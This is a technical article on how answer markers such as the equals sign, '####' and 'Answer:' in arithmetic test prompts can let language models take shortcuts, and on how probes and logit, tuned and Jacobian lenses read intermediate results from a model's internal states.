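# Answer markers in test prompts: how an equals sign can stand in for the task, and how to test a model without one

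## What answer markers, shortcuts and probes are

An answer marker is a token or short string in a prompt that signals that the answer comes next. The equals sign at the end of "(7 + 2) * 4 =" is an answer marker, and so is "Answer:" at the end of a quiz question. People who write tests for language models like markers because they fix where the reply begins and what form it takes, so a script can score thousands of replies. But a marker can let a model produce the right output without using the skill under test. Researchers who examine a model's internal activity at the marker to see whether it worked out an intermediate result may detect only the output it is about to write.

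### How a language model processes a prompt

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, a digit or a symbol. Models differ in how they split numbers. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta that has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 1,000. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, used models that give each digit its own token. Llama 3 therefore produces the number 36 in one prediction, while a digit-by-digit model needs two, "3" and then "6".

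Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce a longer text, a program uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The model answers questions by this same process. For example, 36 is a likely continuation of a text that ends in "(7 + 2) * 4 =", though a continuation can be likely for more than one reason.

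A language model passes its input through a stack of layers to predict the next token. At every token position it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which is its internal state at that position. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the residual stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the state encodes little more than which token is at that position. By the last layer, a fixed table of weights called the unembedding matrix can convert the state into scores for the next token.

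Each layer makes two additions to the state. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that handles each position separately, transforms what has arrived. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, write the update as a sum:

state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + MLP output

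The attention output at position t depends on the states at positions 1 to t and on nothing further along. A position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. For "(7 + 2) * 4 =", with one token per symbol, this limits what the model can have worked out by each point:

| Token | Numbers available there | Furthest result possible |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | none |
| 2 | 7, 2 | 9, if the model adds before the bracket closes |
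| ) | 7, 2 | 9, now certain to be needed as a unit |
| 4 | 7, 2, 4 | 36, if the expression ends here |
| = | 7, 2, 4 | 36 |

The equals sign adds no new number to the prompt. It marks the end of the expression and signals that a result comes next, so a researcher who looks only at that token will struggle to separate the two roles. It is still the natural place to look, because in the models that Stolfo and colleagues examined, attention carried the operands and the operator to the last token of the prompt, and MLPs in the middle and late layers produced the result there.

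### Markers, intermediate values and shortcuts

Outside arithmetic, the marker is usually a word. lm-evaluation-harness is a tool for running standard tests on language models, and the sample templates in its guide *Your First Task* put the question first and end with "Answer:". The marker can also be in the model's reply. lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates* explains a setting that begins the reply with "The answer is: ", so the model only has to continue from there. Someone who inspects only the questions will miss this kind of marker.

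*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. In its reference solutions, the marker "####" always comes before the final number (*Tandem Training for Language Models*, 2025). The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, gives a sample problem about a girl who sells hair clips. The solution divides 48 by 2 to get 24, adds 48 and 24 to get 72, and ends with "#### 72". Since 72 is already in the text, a model can complete the last line by copying the last number, without doing any arithmetic. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, found small models doing this. Each step of the solution also has an equals sign, which marks the result of that step.

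Whether a marker does harm depends on what the test is for. The intended computation is the set of steps the test is meant to measure, as opposed to any other way of reaching the same output. For "(7 + 2) * 4 =", those steps are adding 7 and 2, then multiplying the sum by 4. The sum, 9, is an intermediate value, which the intended computation needs but which appears in neither the prompt nor the output.

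That last condition is easy to break by accident. In "(2 + 2) * 4 =", the sum is 4, which is already in the prompt, and in "(7 + 2) * 1 =", the sum is also the answer. A researcher who found the sum in the model's internal state could not tell whether it was the intermediate result, or just an operand in the first expression and the upcoming output in the second. With 7, 2 and 4, the sum is 9, which is neither an operand nor the answer.

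A token-level shortcut produces the right output by relying on particular surface tokens or their positions instead of doing the intended computation. Copying the number before "####" is a simple example. Arithmetic allows subtler shortcuts. A model could print 36 after "(7 + 2) * 4 =" in at least three ways.

- It computes 9 and then 36.
- It recalls a stored pattern. If the training text contained this expression, or many that look like it, the model may have learned to follow the string with 36, and no 9 need arise anywhere.
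- It combines partial rules. One rule, about size, puts the result of such operands somewhere in the thirties. Another, about the last digit, gives 6, because 7 times 4 ends in 8, 2 times 4 is 8, and 8 plus 8 ends in 6. Only 36 satisfies both.

A model that writes one digit at a time doesn't even have to combine the partial rules in one place, because the size rule is enough to produce the "3" and the last-digit rule the "6".

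Nikankin and colleagues found partial rules of this sort in four models. They traced the answers to two-number problems such as "226 - 68 =" to individual neurons, each of which responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One neuron was active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the number tokens in that range. Many small increases of this kind combined to give the correct token the highest score. The team classified 91% of the 3,200 most influential neurons for each operator as such heuristics, and concluded that the models relied on neither a robust algorithm nor memorization. Because their problems had a single operation, and therefore no intermediate value, it is unclear how far the finding applies to "(7 + 2) * 4 =".

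A test writer has to decide whether to test for correct sums or for working in steps before anyone can call a model's method illegitimate. If the test is for correct sums, it is fair to say that a model with enough good rules can do arithmetic. Those rules are a shortcut if the test is for whether the model works in steps.

A correct answer doesn't show which route the model took, because all three end in 36. Even a perfect score on a hundred such items fits any of them. Wrong answers are a little more informative (a model that prints 46 has perhaps got the last digit from one rule and the size from a less accurate one), but researchers who study internal states often discard them. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) built 8,547 expressions with three numbers and two operators, and kept the 4,401 that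 their model answered correctly. This filter is sensible, since an intermediate value is hard to look for in a calculation that went wrong, but it leaves only right answers, which don't identify the route that produced them.

### Two questions behind the word "probe"

Researchers say they "probe" a model when they ask it a tricky question, but they also use "probe" for a classifier trained on a model's internal states. Using the same word for both conflates whether a question tests the intended skill with whether a classifier detects the intended value. These need separate evidence, because the first concerns the prompt and the possible ways to reach its answer, while the second concerns the classifier as a measuring instrument. It is safer to call the test question an "item" and keep "probe" for the classifier.

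Whether a probe finds a value doesn't settle whether the model computed it. Suppose a model has memorized that "(7 + 2) * 4 =" goes with 36. A probe may still report 9, because the model's state contains traces of 7 and 2 and the probe can add them itself. If another model does compute 9, a probe may miss it because it reads the state at the wrong token or layer, or because it was trained on too few examples to find the pattern.

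A linear probe is the simplest common design. It takes the internal state h at one layer and one token, the readout position, and gives every candidate value v a score that is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state: score(v) = w_v · h + b_v. The value with the highest score is the probe's prediction. To build one for the example, a researcher would run the model on many prompts of the form "(a + b) * c =", record the state at the equals sign and label each state with a + b. The researcher would then fit the weights on most of the prompts and measure accuracy on the rest. Nikankin and colleagues trained such a probe for every layer and position, with 1,000 possible answers as labels. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports results for several kinds of probe on the state at the equals signs inside worked solutions. The best of them recovered the correct result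 of a step 80% to 90% of the time in the best layers.

Such accuracy shows that the label can be recovered from the state, but not that the model computed it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* gives the example of a network trained to sort a camera's pictures by subject, from which nobody concludes that the camera has learned to recognize subjects. Researchers prefer linear probes partly because a weighted sum limits what the probe can compute on its own. The same post proposes control tasks, with random labels, to measure how much the probe can still learn by itself. Using a linear probe is a weaker precaution for a sum such as 7 + 2, because addition is itself a weighted sum.

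The logit lens needs no labels and no training. It multiplies the state at an intermediate layer by the model's own unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining layers, to produce a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. If "9" ranks near the top at a middle layer and the model then prints 36, the state at that layer favoured a number that the model never wrote. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.2 3B with prompts such as "2 + 3 * 3 =", where the intermediate value is also 9 and the answer is 11. The intermediate value reached the top of the list somewhere between layers 16 and 27 in 63.6% of the correctly answered prompts. The remaining 36.4% are hard to interpret, because the model may have computed the answer another way or represented the value in a form that the lens does not show.

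The lens works poorly in early layers, where the state does not yet use the final layer's coordinates. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* corrects for this with a Jacobian lens, which first maps the state to the final layer using its average effect on what the model writes now or later. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the top of the Jacobian lens's list showed the unwritten intermediate results, first 21 and then 42, and showed the answer 49 only in the final layers. The same paper found that on prompts with unwritten intermediate steps, the tuned lens, a variant trained to match the model's output, tends to show the answer without first showing those steps. Without an extension, any lens can show only what a single token in the vocabulary can name.

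### The order of work

Merin sets out a sequence of five tests for a value that a model may have computed. The tests start from the model's internal state and check, among other things, whether the value is more than a copy of the inputs and whether the model uses it. Someone building a test needs to start earlier, with the prompt, because if the prompt lets the model take a shortcut, a probe result may describe the wrong process.

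1. Name the intended computation. Write down its steps, the intermediate value and the first token at which that value could exist. In the example these are an addition and a multiplication, 9, and the "2" (or the closing bracket, if the model waits for it).
2. Look for the cue. Go through the full text that the model receives, including whatever the testing software adds, and mark every token that announces an answer and every place where the answer already stands.
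3. Rewrite the prompt so that it calls for the same computation with no answer marker at or before the place where the model is tested.
4. Compare the two versions on the same numbers. A drop in accuracy may mean that the marker supported a shortcut, but it may also mean that the new wording is harder to follow.
5. Test the probe. Find out how well it could do from the inputs alone, and credit the model only with what goes beyond that.
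6. Test whether the model uses the value. Change the part of the internal state that encodes 9 and see whether the output moves to match, since a value can be present in a state and play no part in the answer.

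## How an answer marker can let a model skip the task

Whether a model can copy the answer at an answer marker depends on the text before the marker. If a worked solution ends in 72, the model can copy that number after the marker "####". It can't copy the answer after the equals sign in "(7 + 2) * 4 =", because 36 doesn't appear in the prompt, so any shortcut there has to work some other way.

### Copying the number next to the marker

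Liu studied copying in three small models with roughly one to two billion weights each: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. The models solved 67%, 46% and 66% of the first 500 test problems in GSM8K, respectively, when they wrote out their own reasoning. Liu then used prefix completion on the problems each model had solved. In this method, a program starts the model's reply with a worked solution, as if the model had written it, adds "####" and lets the model continue. Liu could then edit the solution and see which edits changed the answer.

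The table gives the percentage of correct answers after each edit. The set of problems differs slightly between rows because some edits did not work on every problem.

| Text before "####" | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited solution | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Answer kept, other numbers altered | 100 | 99 | 58 |
| All numbers altered, including the answer | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Correct steps, wrong number in the answer's place | 8 | 8 | 1 |
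| Correct steps, cut off before the answer | 40 | 18 | 6 |
| No solution at all | 11 | 2 | 1 |

Altering the intermediate numbers barely affected accuracy. In the hair-clip problem from GSM8K, this edit would change the 48 and the 24 but leave the final 72, and Qwen still answered every problem edited this way correctly. Having the final answer in the solution raised accuracy by between 54 percentage points (Gemma) and 92 (Qwen). Gemma's increase was smaller mainly because it often answered incorrectly even after an unedited solution. For all three models, the increase was 88% to 92% of the model's accuracy on unedited solutions.

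Inability to calculate explains only part of the models' copying. When the steps were correct but the final number was wrong, Qwen got 8% right. When Liu removed the final number and kept most of the steps, it got 40% right. In about three quarters of these shortened solutions, one operation on numbers in the last remaining sentence gave the answer. Qwen could do some of that arithmetic, but it usually copied the final number when there was one. The same change raised Llama's accuracy by only 10 points and Gemma's by 5.

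The answer's position also mattered. Liu shuffled the solution steps and varied where the step containing the answer appeared. Qwen's accuracy stayed between 61% and 69% except when that step came last, directly before the marker, and then accuracy rose to 99%.

The most direct way to expose copying is to plant a wrong answer. In one problem whose answer was 72, Liu left the correct solution in place and added the sentence "Therefore, the answer is 45." Qwen answered 45. Across all the problems, Qwen and Llama gave the planted number 87% to 95% of the time. Gemma gave it 12% to 19% of the time, measured on the 196 problems where its answer was readable when the planted sentence was absent. Liu describes Gemma's resistance as a gate that lets some numbers through and blocks others.

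The wording around the planted number strongly affected how often the models copied it. Qwen copied it in 89% of cases when a sentence presented it as the answer, 77% when it came in a casual correction ("But wait, actually it should be ..."), 45% when it stood alone, and 21% when it followed "Note:". Llama also copied the number far more often when the wording presented it as an answer.

The choice of delimiter hardly mattered. Qwen copied at about the same rate after "####", "Answer:" and "The answer is", and both Qwen and Llama copied at least 90% of the time after invented strings such as "##FINAL##". So a string doesn't have to be familiar to work as an answer marker. But Liu's prefix-completion tests always ended in a delimiter, so we can't tell from them how much of the copying the delimiter causes. The tests also didn't include an equals sign as a delimiter.

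Liu also let the models write their own solutions. The models' final answers matched the last number in their reasoning 96% to 97% of the time, and at least 90% of the time when the answer was wrong. Liu takes the matches on wrong answers as a sign of copying, but they are weaker evidence than the edits, because a model that made a mistake in its last calculation and then correctly reported the result would also produce a match.

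In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) found a similar dependence by pairing right and wrong reasoning with right and wrong answer lines. Qwen 2.5-3B was correct 95% of the time when wrong reasoning came before a correct answer line, but 40% of the time when correct reasoning came before a wrong answer line.

Larger models copied more selectively. In Liu's tests, the presence of the answer still accounted for 94 points of Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy and 80 points of Llama-3.1-8B's, but Qwen copied a planted number in only about 10% of cases, and Llama in 5% to 32%. Correct intermediate steps also raised Llama's accuracy by 20 points, though they had added almost nothing to the 1B version's. Liu calls these results preliminary because they come from two models.

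Garcia's results for 7B models look much worse. Qwen 2.5-7B got none of 200 problems right when given a wrong answer line. This may be because Liu left the correct answer statement in the text and added a wrong one, while Garcia replaced the correct statement and, in this test, used a more forceful wrong ending. In Garcia's study, the effect nearly disappeared at 32B, where Qwen followed the wrong line 1% of the time. Neither set of results can be assumed to hold for today's largest models without a new test.

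All of this concerns how a model reads a finished solution and leaves open whether the model calculated while writing one. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) argues that models do calculate as they write out a chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning before an answer. A model may do both, working out 72 in its last step and then copying it after the marker. Other parts of a solution can also be useful besides the last number. *What Makes Chain-of-Thought Work at Probe Time?* (Wang and Wei, 2026) found that even a solution with its words in random order led to much better answers than no solution.

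Given "(7 + 2) * 4 =", a model that copied the nearest number would print 4, so wrong answers that repeat the last operand are worth counting. If the prompt also contains solved examples, the test writer should check that none of them has the answer 36, because a model could copy that answer and appear to have calculated it.

### Partial rules in place of an algorithm

Partial rules let a model reach an answer that the prompt does not contain. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues found such rules in individual neurons and called them a "bag of heuristics". Their prompts were four tokens long, including the equals sign, and contained no solved examples. The model had to produce the whole result as its next token, without writing out any steps.

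To test whether the rules caused the answers, the team switched neurons off by setting their activity to zero. Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Accuracy did not fall further partly because the model uses several rules for each problem, so the remaining rules still supported the right answer. In a second experiment, the team chose neurons from all the rules that applied to a given problem. Switching off 25 of these per layer brought the accuracy of one model, Pythia-6.9B, close to zero. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced accuracy much less.

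Pythia's developers have published copies of the model from different stages of training, so the team also looked for an earlier method that the rules might have replaced, but found none. The rules already accounted for most of the accuracy in the first copy that was good at arithmetic, and the final set of rules built up gradually from there.

The rules do not always produce the right answer. The team compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from Llama 3 8B. The incorrect answers involved more matching neurons on average, contrary to the team's expectation, but those neurons gave the right token a slightly weaker total push. Mistakes of this kind should be near misses, more like 168 than 731 for "226 - 68 =", where the right answer is 158.

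Later work adds to this account but does not settle whether models also have a general method for arithmetic. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a generalized helix, a curve that goes round at several regular intervals as the numbers grow. The models add using what the paper calls the Clock algorithm. For example, on a clock face with ten marks, moving 5 marks forward from 7 leads to 2, the last digit of 12. Other intervals supply other information about the sum.

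This is a real algorithm, and the paper presents it as one. But the two accounts may overlap, since a neuron that responds to a particular last digit could be part of such a clock. Nikankin and colleagues had already argued that the heuristics draw partly on the periodic features found in earlier work. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), which studied Llama 3 8B, still listed evidence for both algorithms and heuristics.

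*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) identified a more specific rule, in which models look only one digit ahead to handle carries. Models write a sum from left to right, but carries travel from right to left. For 147 + 255, looking one digit ahead is not enough. The hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits to 9, so the tens produce a carry only if the units do. The units add up to 12, which makes the correct sum 402, but a model that looked no further than the tens could easily begin with a 3. The problem gets worse when there are more numbers to add, and the paper found it in every model it examined, however the model split numbers into tokens. Wrong leading digits on sums with long carries would be a sign of this rule.

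By 2026, researchers were building on the finding that such neurons exist. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which removing arithmetic neurons sharply reduced arithmetic performance but left many other abilities comparatively intact. It investigates whether the same neurons operate when a problem appears in symbols, words or computer code.

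The equals sign is only where the rules produce their result, but they respond to the numbers and the operator. Nikankin and colleagues used the sign in every prompt, so their experiments do not show that the rules depend on it. A model may still use the rules when a test leaves the sign out.

### Chaining numbers without their roles

A model can also use all the right numbers but ignore how they relate to each other. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model design from 2019, from scratch on chains of additions and subtractions. Each problem defined variables one after another and ended with a query for the last one, as in "a=6+2,b=a-3,c=4+b,c>>?". The arithmetic was modulo 23, so numbers wrapped round to 0 after 22, which kept every number small enough to be a single token.

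When the definitions always appeared in the order of calculation, the model learned to work step by step. It solved all the problems with up to five steps, the longest in its training data, 99% of those with six, and nearly 90% of those with seven. The team then restricted how far back each token could attend. The model failed completely when tokens could attend only to the current step, but accuracy recovered quickly once they could also attend to the previous one. We would expect this if each step used the result of the one before.

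The team then trained the model on the same problems with the definitions in random order. Accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40%. On five-step problems with the definitions in their natural order, the model still solved 92% when no variable was subtracted, but only 20% when one was and 4% when two were.

The example shows why subtraction matters. In "a=6+2,b=a-3,c=4+b", the correct steps give a = 8, b = 5 and c = 9. A model can reach the same result by stringing the numbers together with their signs, 6 + 2 - 3 + 4 = 9, without working out a or b. If the middle definition is changed to "b=3-a", the correct values are b = -5 and c = -1, which is 22 modulo 23. The numbers are the same and there is still one minus sign, so a model that strings them together as before still gets 9.

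Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain why GPT-2's accuracy fell on problems that subtract a variable. Lin and colleagues tested this explanation on the model that had learned from a fixed order, and its accuracy varied only slightly with the number of subtracted variables, even on seven-step problems. The evidence would be stronger if GPT-2's wrong answers matched the chained sum, since falling accuracy alone doesn't show that they do.

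The same weakness appeared in much larger models from 2024 when the team told them to answer without writing out steps. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. It did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two, so the number of steps doesn't explain the drop. The argument that GPT-4o used the same shortcut as GPT-2 is less secure, though, because there was no version of GPT-4o trained on a fixed order to compare it with.

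The equals signs here assign values to variables rather than marking where the answer goes, and the question comes at the end as "c>>?", so deleting a final equals sign would not prevent this shortcut. The running example, "(7 + 2) * 4", allows a similar one. A model that ignored the brackets and worked from left to right would still get the correct answer, 36. In "4 * (7 + 2)", the same mistake would give 30 instead of 36.

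### The equals sign as a learned convention

In mathematics the equals sign states that two things have the same value, so swapping the sides changes nothing. But people often read it as an instruction to calculate. *How Physics Textbooks Embed Meaning in the Equals Sign* (2018) reviews research in which students began with this "do it" reading and only gradually came to see the sign as a relation. Young children are comfortable with "2 + 4 = □" but struggle with "□ = 2 + 4". Language models may well have picked up the same habit, since they learn from text that people wrote.

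In *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math*, Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4o treats the two sides of an equation differently. They wrote each equation in both directions and asked the model for a word problem for each version. For 4 + 3x = 9x - 2, GPT-4o wrote about Sally, who has 4 candies and gets 3 more for each sticker, and Jimmy, who gets 9 for each sticker and loses 2. For 9x - 2 = 4 + 3x, it wrote about Alex, who starts with nine packs of trading cards and gives 2 cards away.

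The team then gave GPT-4o the word problems and asked for the equations. Over five runs of 200 pairs, it recovered the equation in its original direction 52% of the time and in the opposite direction 0.2%. The two figures should have been about equal if the direction had made no difference to the word problems. The model had evidently encoded the order of the sides in the word problems and could recover it from them.

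This is good evidence that GPT-4o does not treat the equals sign as purely symmetrical. It doesn't show that an equals sign at the end of a prompt triggers a shortcut, because the equals signs in this study were in the middle of complete equations, with no answer left to fill in.

*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) is closer to the case of a final equals sign. It gave 13 models the same sums in digits, ending in "=", and in English, Spanish and Italian words, ending in "equals", "es igual a" and "fa". This design can show whether a model handles different ways of announcing a result, but it can't isolate the effect of the equals sign, because the way the numbers are written changes along with the ending and every version keeps some marker.

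The evidence for copying comes from "####", "Answer:" and similar strings, while the evidence for partial rules comes from prompts that end in "=". Neither supports the claim that the equals sign makes models copy.

### When a marker is a fair instruction

One can reasonably object to treating markers as a defect, because without one, "(7 + 2) * 4" is unfinished text that could continue with another operation, a full stop or an equals sign. Nothing in the text shows that the test writer wants the value. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) varies the wording to set different tasks. A prompt that begins "The spelled-out form of 2 * 12 + 3" calls for "two times twelve plus three", while one that asks for "the answer to" the same expression in words calls for "twenty-seven".

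Boguraev and colleagues argue more broadly that mathematical notation is a form of communication. People choose among equivalent ways to write something to show the reader what they have in mind. On this view, sensitivity to notation is often useful, and a model that ignored notation would be worse at working with people.

The objection also applies to copying. A model that repeats the stated answer after "####" has followed GSM8K's format correctly. Even a model that repeats 45 after the planted "Therefore, the answer is 45." may be reporting what the text presents as its conclusion. That would also explain why Qwen and Llama copied much less when the same number had no such introduction. But if the models were reporting the text's conclusion, a test writer can't use their scores on these items to measure arithmetic.

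The equals sign in "(7 + 2) * 4 =" is easier to defend, because it prompts the model to evaluate the expression without revealing the value. A test writer who only wants to measure how often a model gets such expressions right has little reason to remove it. The sign is a problem for a researcher who looks for the intermediate result, 9, in the model's internal state at the equals sign, just before the model writes 36.

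## What a probe reads at the equals sign

Researchers who look for a calculation inside a model usually read its state at the equals sign, because it is the last token of most arithmetic prompts and the model predicts the answer from there. So by the last layer, that state must encode whatever the model is about to write. In "7 + 2 =", the sum and the next token are both 9, so a probe would find 9 there even if the model had copied it from a solved example earlier in the prompt.

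In "(7 + 2) * 4 =", the sum (9) differs from the answer (36), but a probe can still infer the sum from the answer. If every expression in the probe's training set ends in "* 4 =", each sum has its own answer, so a probe trained to predict sums can score perfectly by detecting only the answers. Varying the multiplier reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. When the first two numbers range from 1 to 9, their sum has 17 possible values. With multipliers from 2 to 9, an answer of 36 narrows these to five (4, 6, 9, 12 and 18). The state may well encode the multiplier too, and the answer and multiplier together determine the sum.

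### How the result forms at the last token

The standard account of where a result arises comes from Stolfo and colleagues, whose main experiments used GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. They took pairs of questions that differed only in their numbers. While the model processed the first question, they saved the output of one component, meaning the attention or the MLP of one layer at one token. They then ran the second question and substituted the saved output at the same place. If the component mattered, the model's probabilities moved away from the second question's answer, r′, and toward the first question's answer, r. The team scored each component by the average relative change:

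effect = ½ × [ (new P(r) − old P(r)) / old P(r) + (old P(r′) − new P(r′)) / new P(r′) ]

"Old" and "new" are the probabilities before and after the substitution. The effect was large in the first layer's MLP at the number tokens, in attention at the last token in layers 11 to 18, and in the MLPs at the last token around layer 20.

A component can score highly because it carries either the operands or the result. To tell these apart, the team repeated the experiment with pairs that share a result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The late MLPs lost most of their effect, while attention kept roughly the same pattern. Most likely, attention moves the operands to the last token and the MLPs at layers 19 and 20 add the result there.

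The team wrote its questions in words, such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?", so the route doesn't depend on an equals sign. In other studies, the equals sign has this role because it comes last in the prompt.

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, investigated how much of this machinery a model needs. They gave Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, sums of three numbers between 0 and 100, and restricted the model in three stages:

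- **Waiting.** For the first 15 layers, no token received information about the other numbers. The team replaced the state at each token with its average over prompts that had the same token in that place but different numbers elsewhere.
- **Transfer.** For the next two layers, the last token could attend to all the others. Every other token could attend only to itself and to the special token that opens the prompt.
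- **Calculation.** For the remaining 15 layers, the last token also had to work alone, apart from the opening token.

The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model had solved. In "A + B + C", it could not add A and B at the token for B, so it must have either computed the intermediate sum at the last token or not computed one at all. Llama 3.1 8B kept at least 96% of its correct answers on every combination of plus and minus with three numbers.

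These results show that the models can manage without calculating at earlier tokens, but they don't rule out that some calculation happens there. The restrictions also hurt performance on products of two numbers, where Llama 3 kept 71% of its correct answers and Llama 3.1 kept 50%. The running example contains a product, and it also has brackets, which the team's templates did not have.

Their three-number template also ends with a space after the equals sign, which the models treat as a separate token. Reading the state at the equals sign would therefore be one token too early. Printing the full list of tokens before choosing a position helps avoid this mistake, especially with chat models, whose software adds more tokens after the user's text.

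*Memory or Reasoning?* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies expressions with brackets and mixed operations, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers. It uses Patchscopes, a method that copies an internal state into a different prompt so that the model's output shows what the state encodes. The receiving prompt was an expression made of zeros, such as "0 + (0 - 0) =". If a state from "3 + (6 - 2) =" made the model write 4, the intermediate result was readable in that state.

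The operands were readable at their own tokens. They faded slowly from about layer 15 and quickly from about layer 30. The intermediate and final results became readable at the last token from about layer 31. In one group of expressions, the intermediate result then faded as the final result grew stronger, which suggests that the model turned one into the other. Two other groups showed different trends, so a model may not pass through the intermediate value on every kind of expression.

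Work on Llama 3.2 3B is consistent with the same route. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues found the intermediate value with the logit lens in 63.6% of correctly answered prompts, and the MLP was always the component that brought it to the top of the lens's list of tokens. When they switched off attention in the first layer, 95.7% of the answers became wrong. Switching it off in any single layer after layer 19 had little effect, presumably because the last token already had the necessary information.

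The 63.6% figure needs some caution. The description of the method counts an intermediate value anywhere in the top ten tokens, but the results describe it as the top token. The top-ten criterion would be much easier to meet, because many of the top tokens after an arithmetic expression are probably numbers. The stated rules for choosing expressions also allow cases such as "(7 + 2) * 1 =", where the intermediate value is also the answer. One in nine expressions of the form (a + b) * c, with digits from 1 to 9, has this problem.

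The team's linear probe could predict the intermediate value accurately from just after the first layer, whereas the lens did not show it before layer 16. Either the lens misses an early form of the value, or the probe computes the value from the operands.

### How far a readout depends on the next token

A trained readout can also fail by predicting the output too well. One example is the tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's output. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains, it has one trained map per layer, which multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a fixed vector, the bias. The tuned lens was designed to fix the logit lens, which fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

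*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the tuned lens with the logit lens and its own Jacobian lens on six sets of prompts. Each prompt has a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The sets cover multi-step factual questions ("multihop"), word associations, multilingual prompts, the order of operations in arithmetic, poetry and typos. The researchers chose one token in each prompt and applied the lenses there.

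They scored the lenses with pass@k, the share of intermediate concepts that appear among a lens's top k tokens in at least one layer. They then plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k and used the area under the curve as a single score. A lens that ranked every concept first in at least one layer would score 1.

The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. It led the logit lens modestly on multihop and association, and substantially on the other four. The tuned lens came last. On one multihop prompt, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then the answer "red" across the layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" only at lower ranks in some layers.

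The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on the association and poetry sets. The researchers read those prompts at tokens followed by a period or a newline, where a lens that predicts the next token is unlikely to show the concept. This suggests that the tuned lens succeeded on the other sets partly because the intermediate concept was related to the next word. The evidence isn't conclusive, because these two sets also differ from the others in subject and perhaps in difficulty. A cleaner test would apply the lens to the same prompt at two positions, only one of which comes just before an informative word.

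The paper also measured how well each lens predicted the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worst through most of the network. In the early layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from its bias, which is the same for every prompt. So a lens can predict better in those layers without using more information from the state.

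A probe trained to predict the answer at the equals sign has nearly the same target as a tuned lens. If it predicts 36 at an early layer for "(7 + 2) * 4 =", the state may only contain enough information for a good guess, before the model has calculated anything. Even a probe trained to predict the intermediate sum can learn to use that guess if sums and answers are correlated in its training set.

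### What the Jacobian lens measures

The Jacobian lens is less tied to the next token because nobody trains it to match one. It starts from the effect that a small change in an internal state would have on the model's final states:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the state at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final,t′ is the state in the last layer at the same or a later position. The derivative is a matrix that gives the change in each number of the final state for a tiny change in each number of the earlier one. Averaging over many prompts produces one matrix, J_ℓ, for each layer. To read a state, the lens applies this matrix and then the model's usual last steps:

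lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

The norm step rescales the result, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If J_ℓ left the state unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

A derivative from a single prompt mixes a state's general tendency to make the model output a word with the way that prompt uses the concept. Averaging over prompts isolates the general tendency. Including later positions also lets a concept score highly when it would affect a word several tokens away. The researchers used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, but as few as ten prompts were enough to outperform the other two lenses.

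In some models, the correction makes a large difference. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives the example of a model describing a sports scene without using the word "ball". At layer 42, the Jacobian lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens showed fragments of punctuation at around 0.001. This is a single case, chosen as characteristic of that model. In Huginn-0125, another model from the same study, the logit lens already showed the right word weakly, and the Jacobian lens mainly made it stand out more.

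The Jacobian lens can still miss a value at the equals sign, or show one that plays no part in the calculation, because its matrix describes an average. A better lens can make 9 easier to see in the middle layers, but all three lenses show the next token, 36, in the last few.

### What the replications can settle

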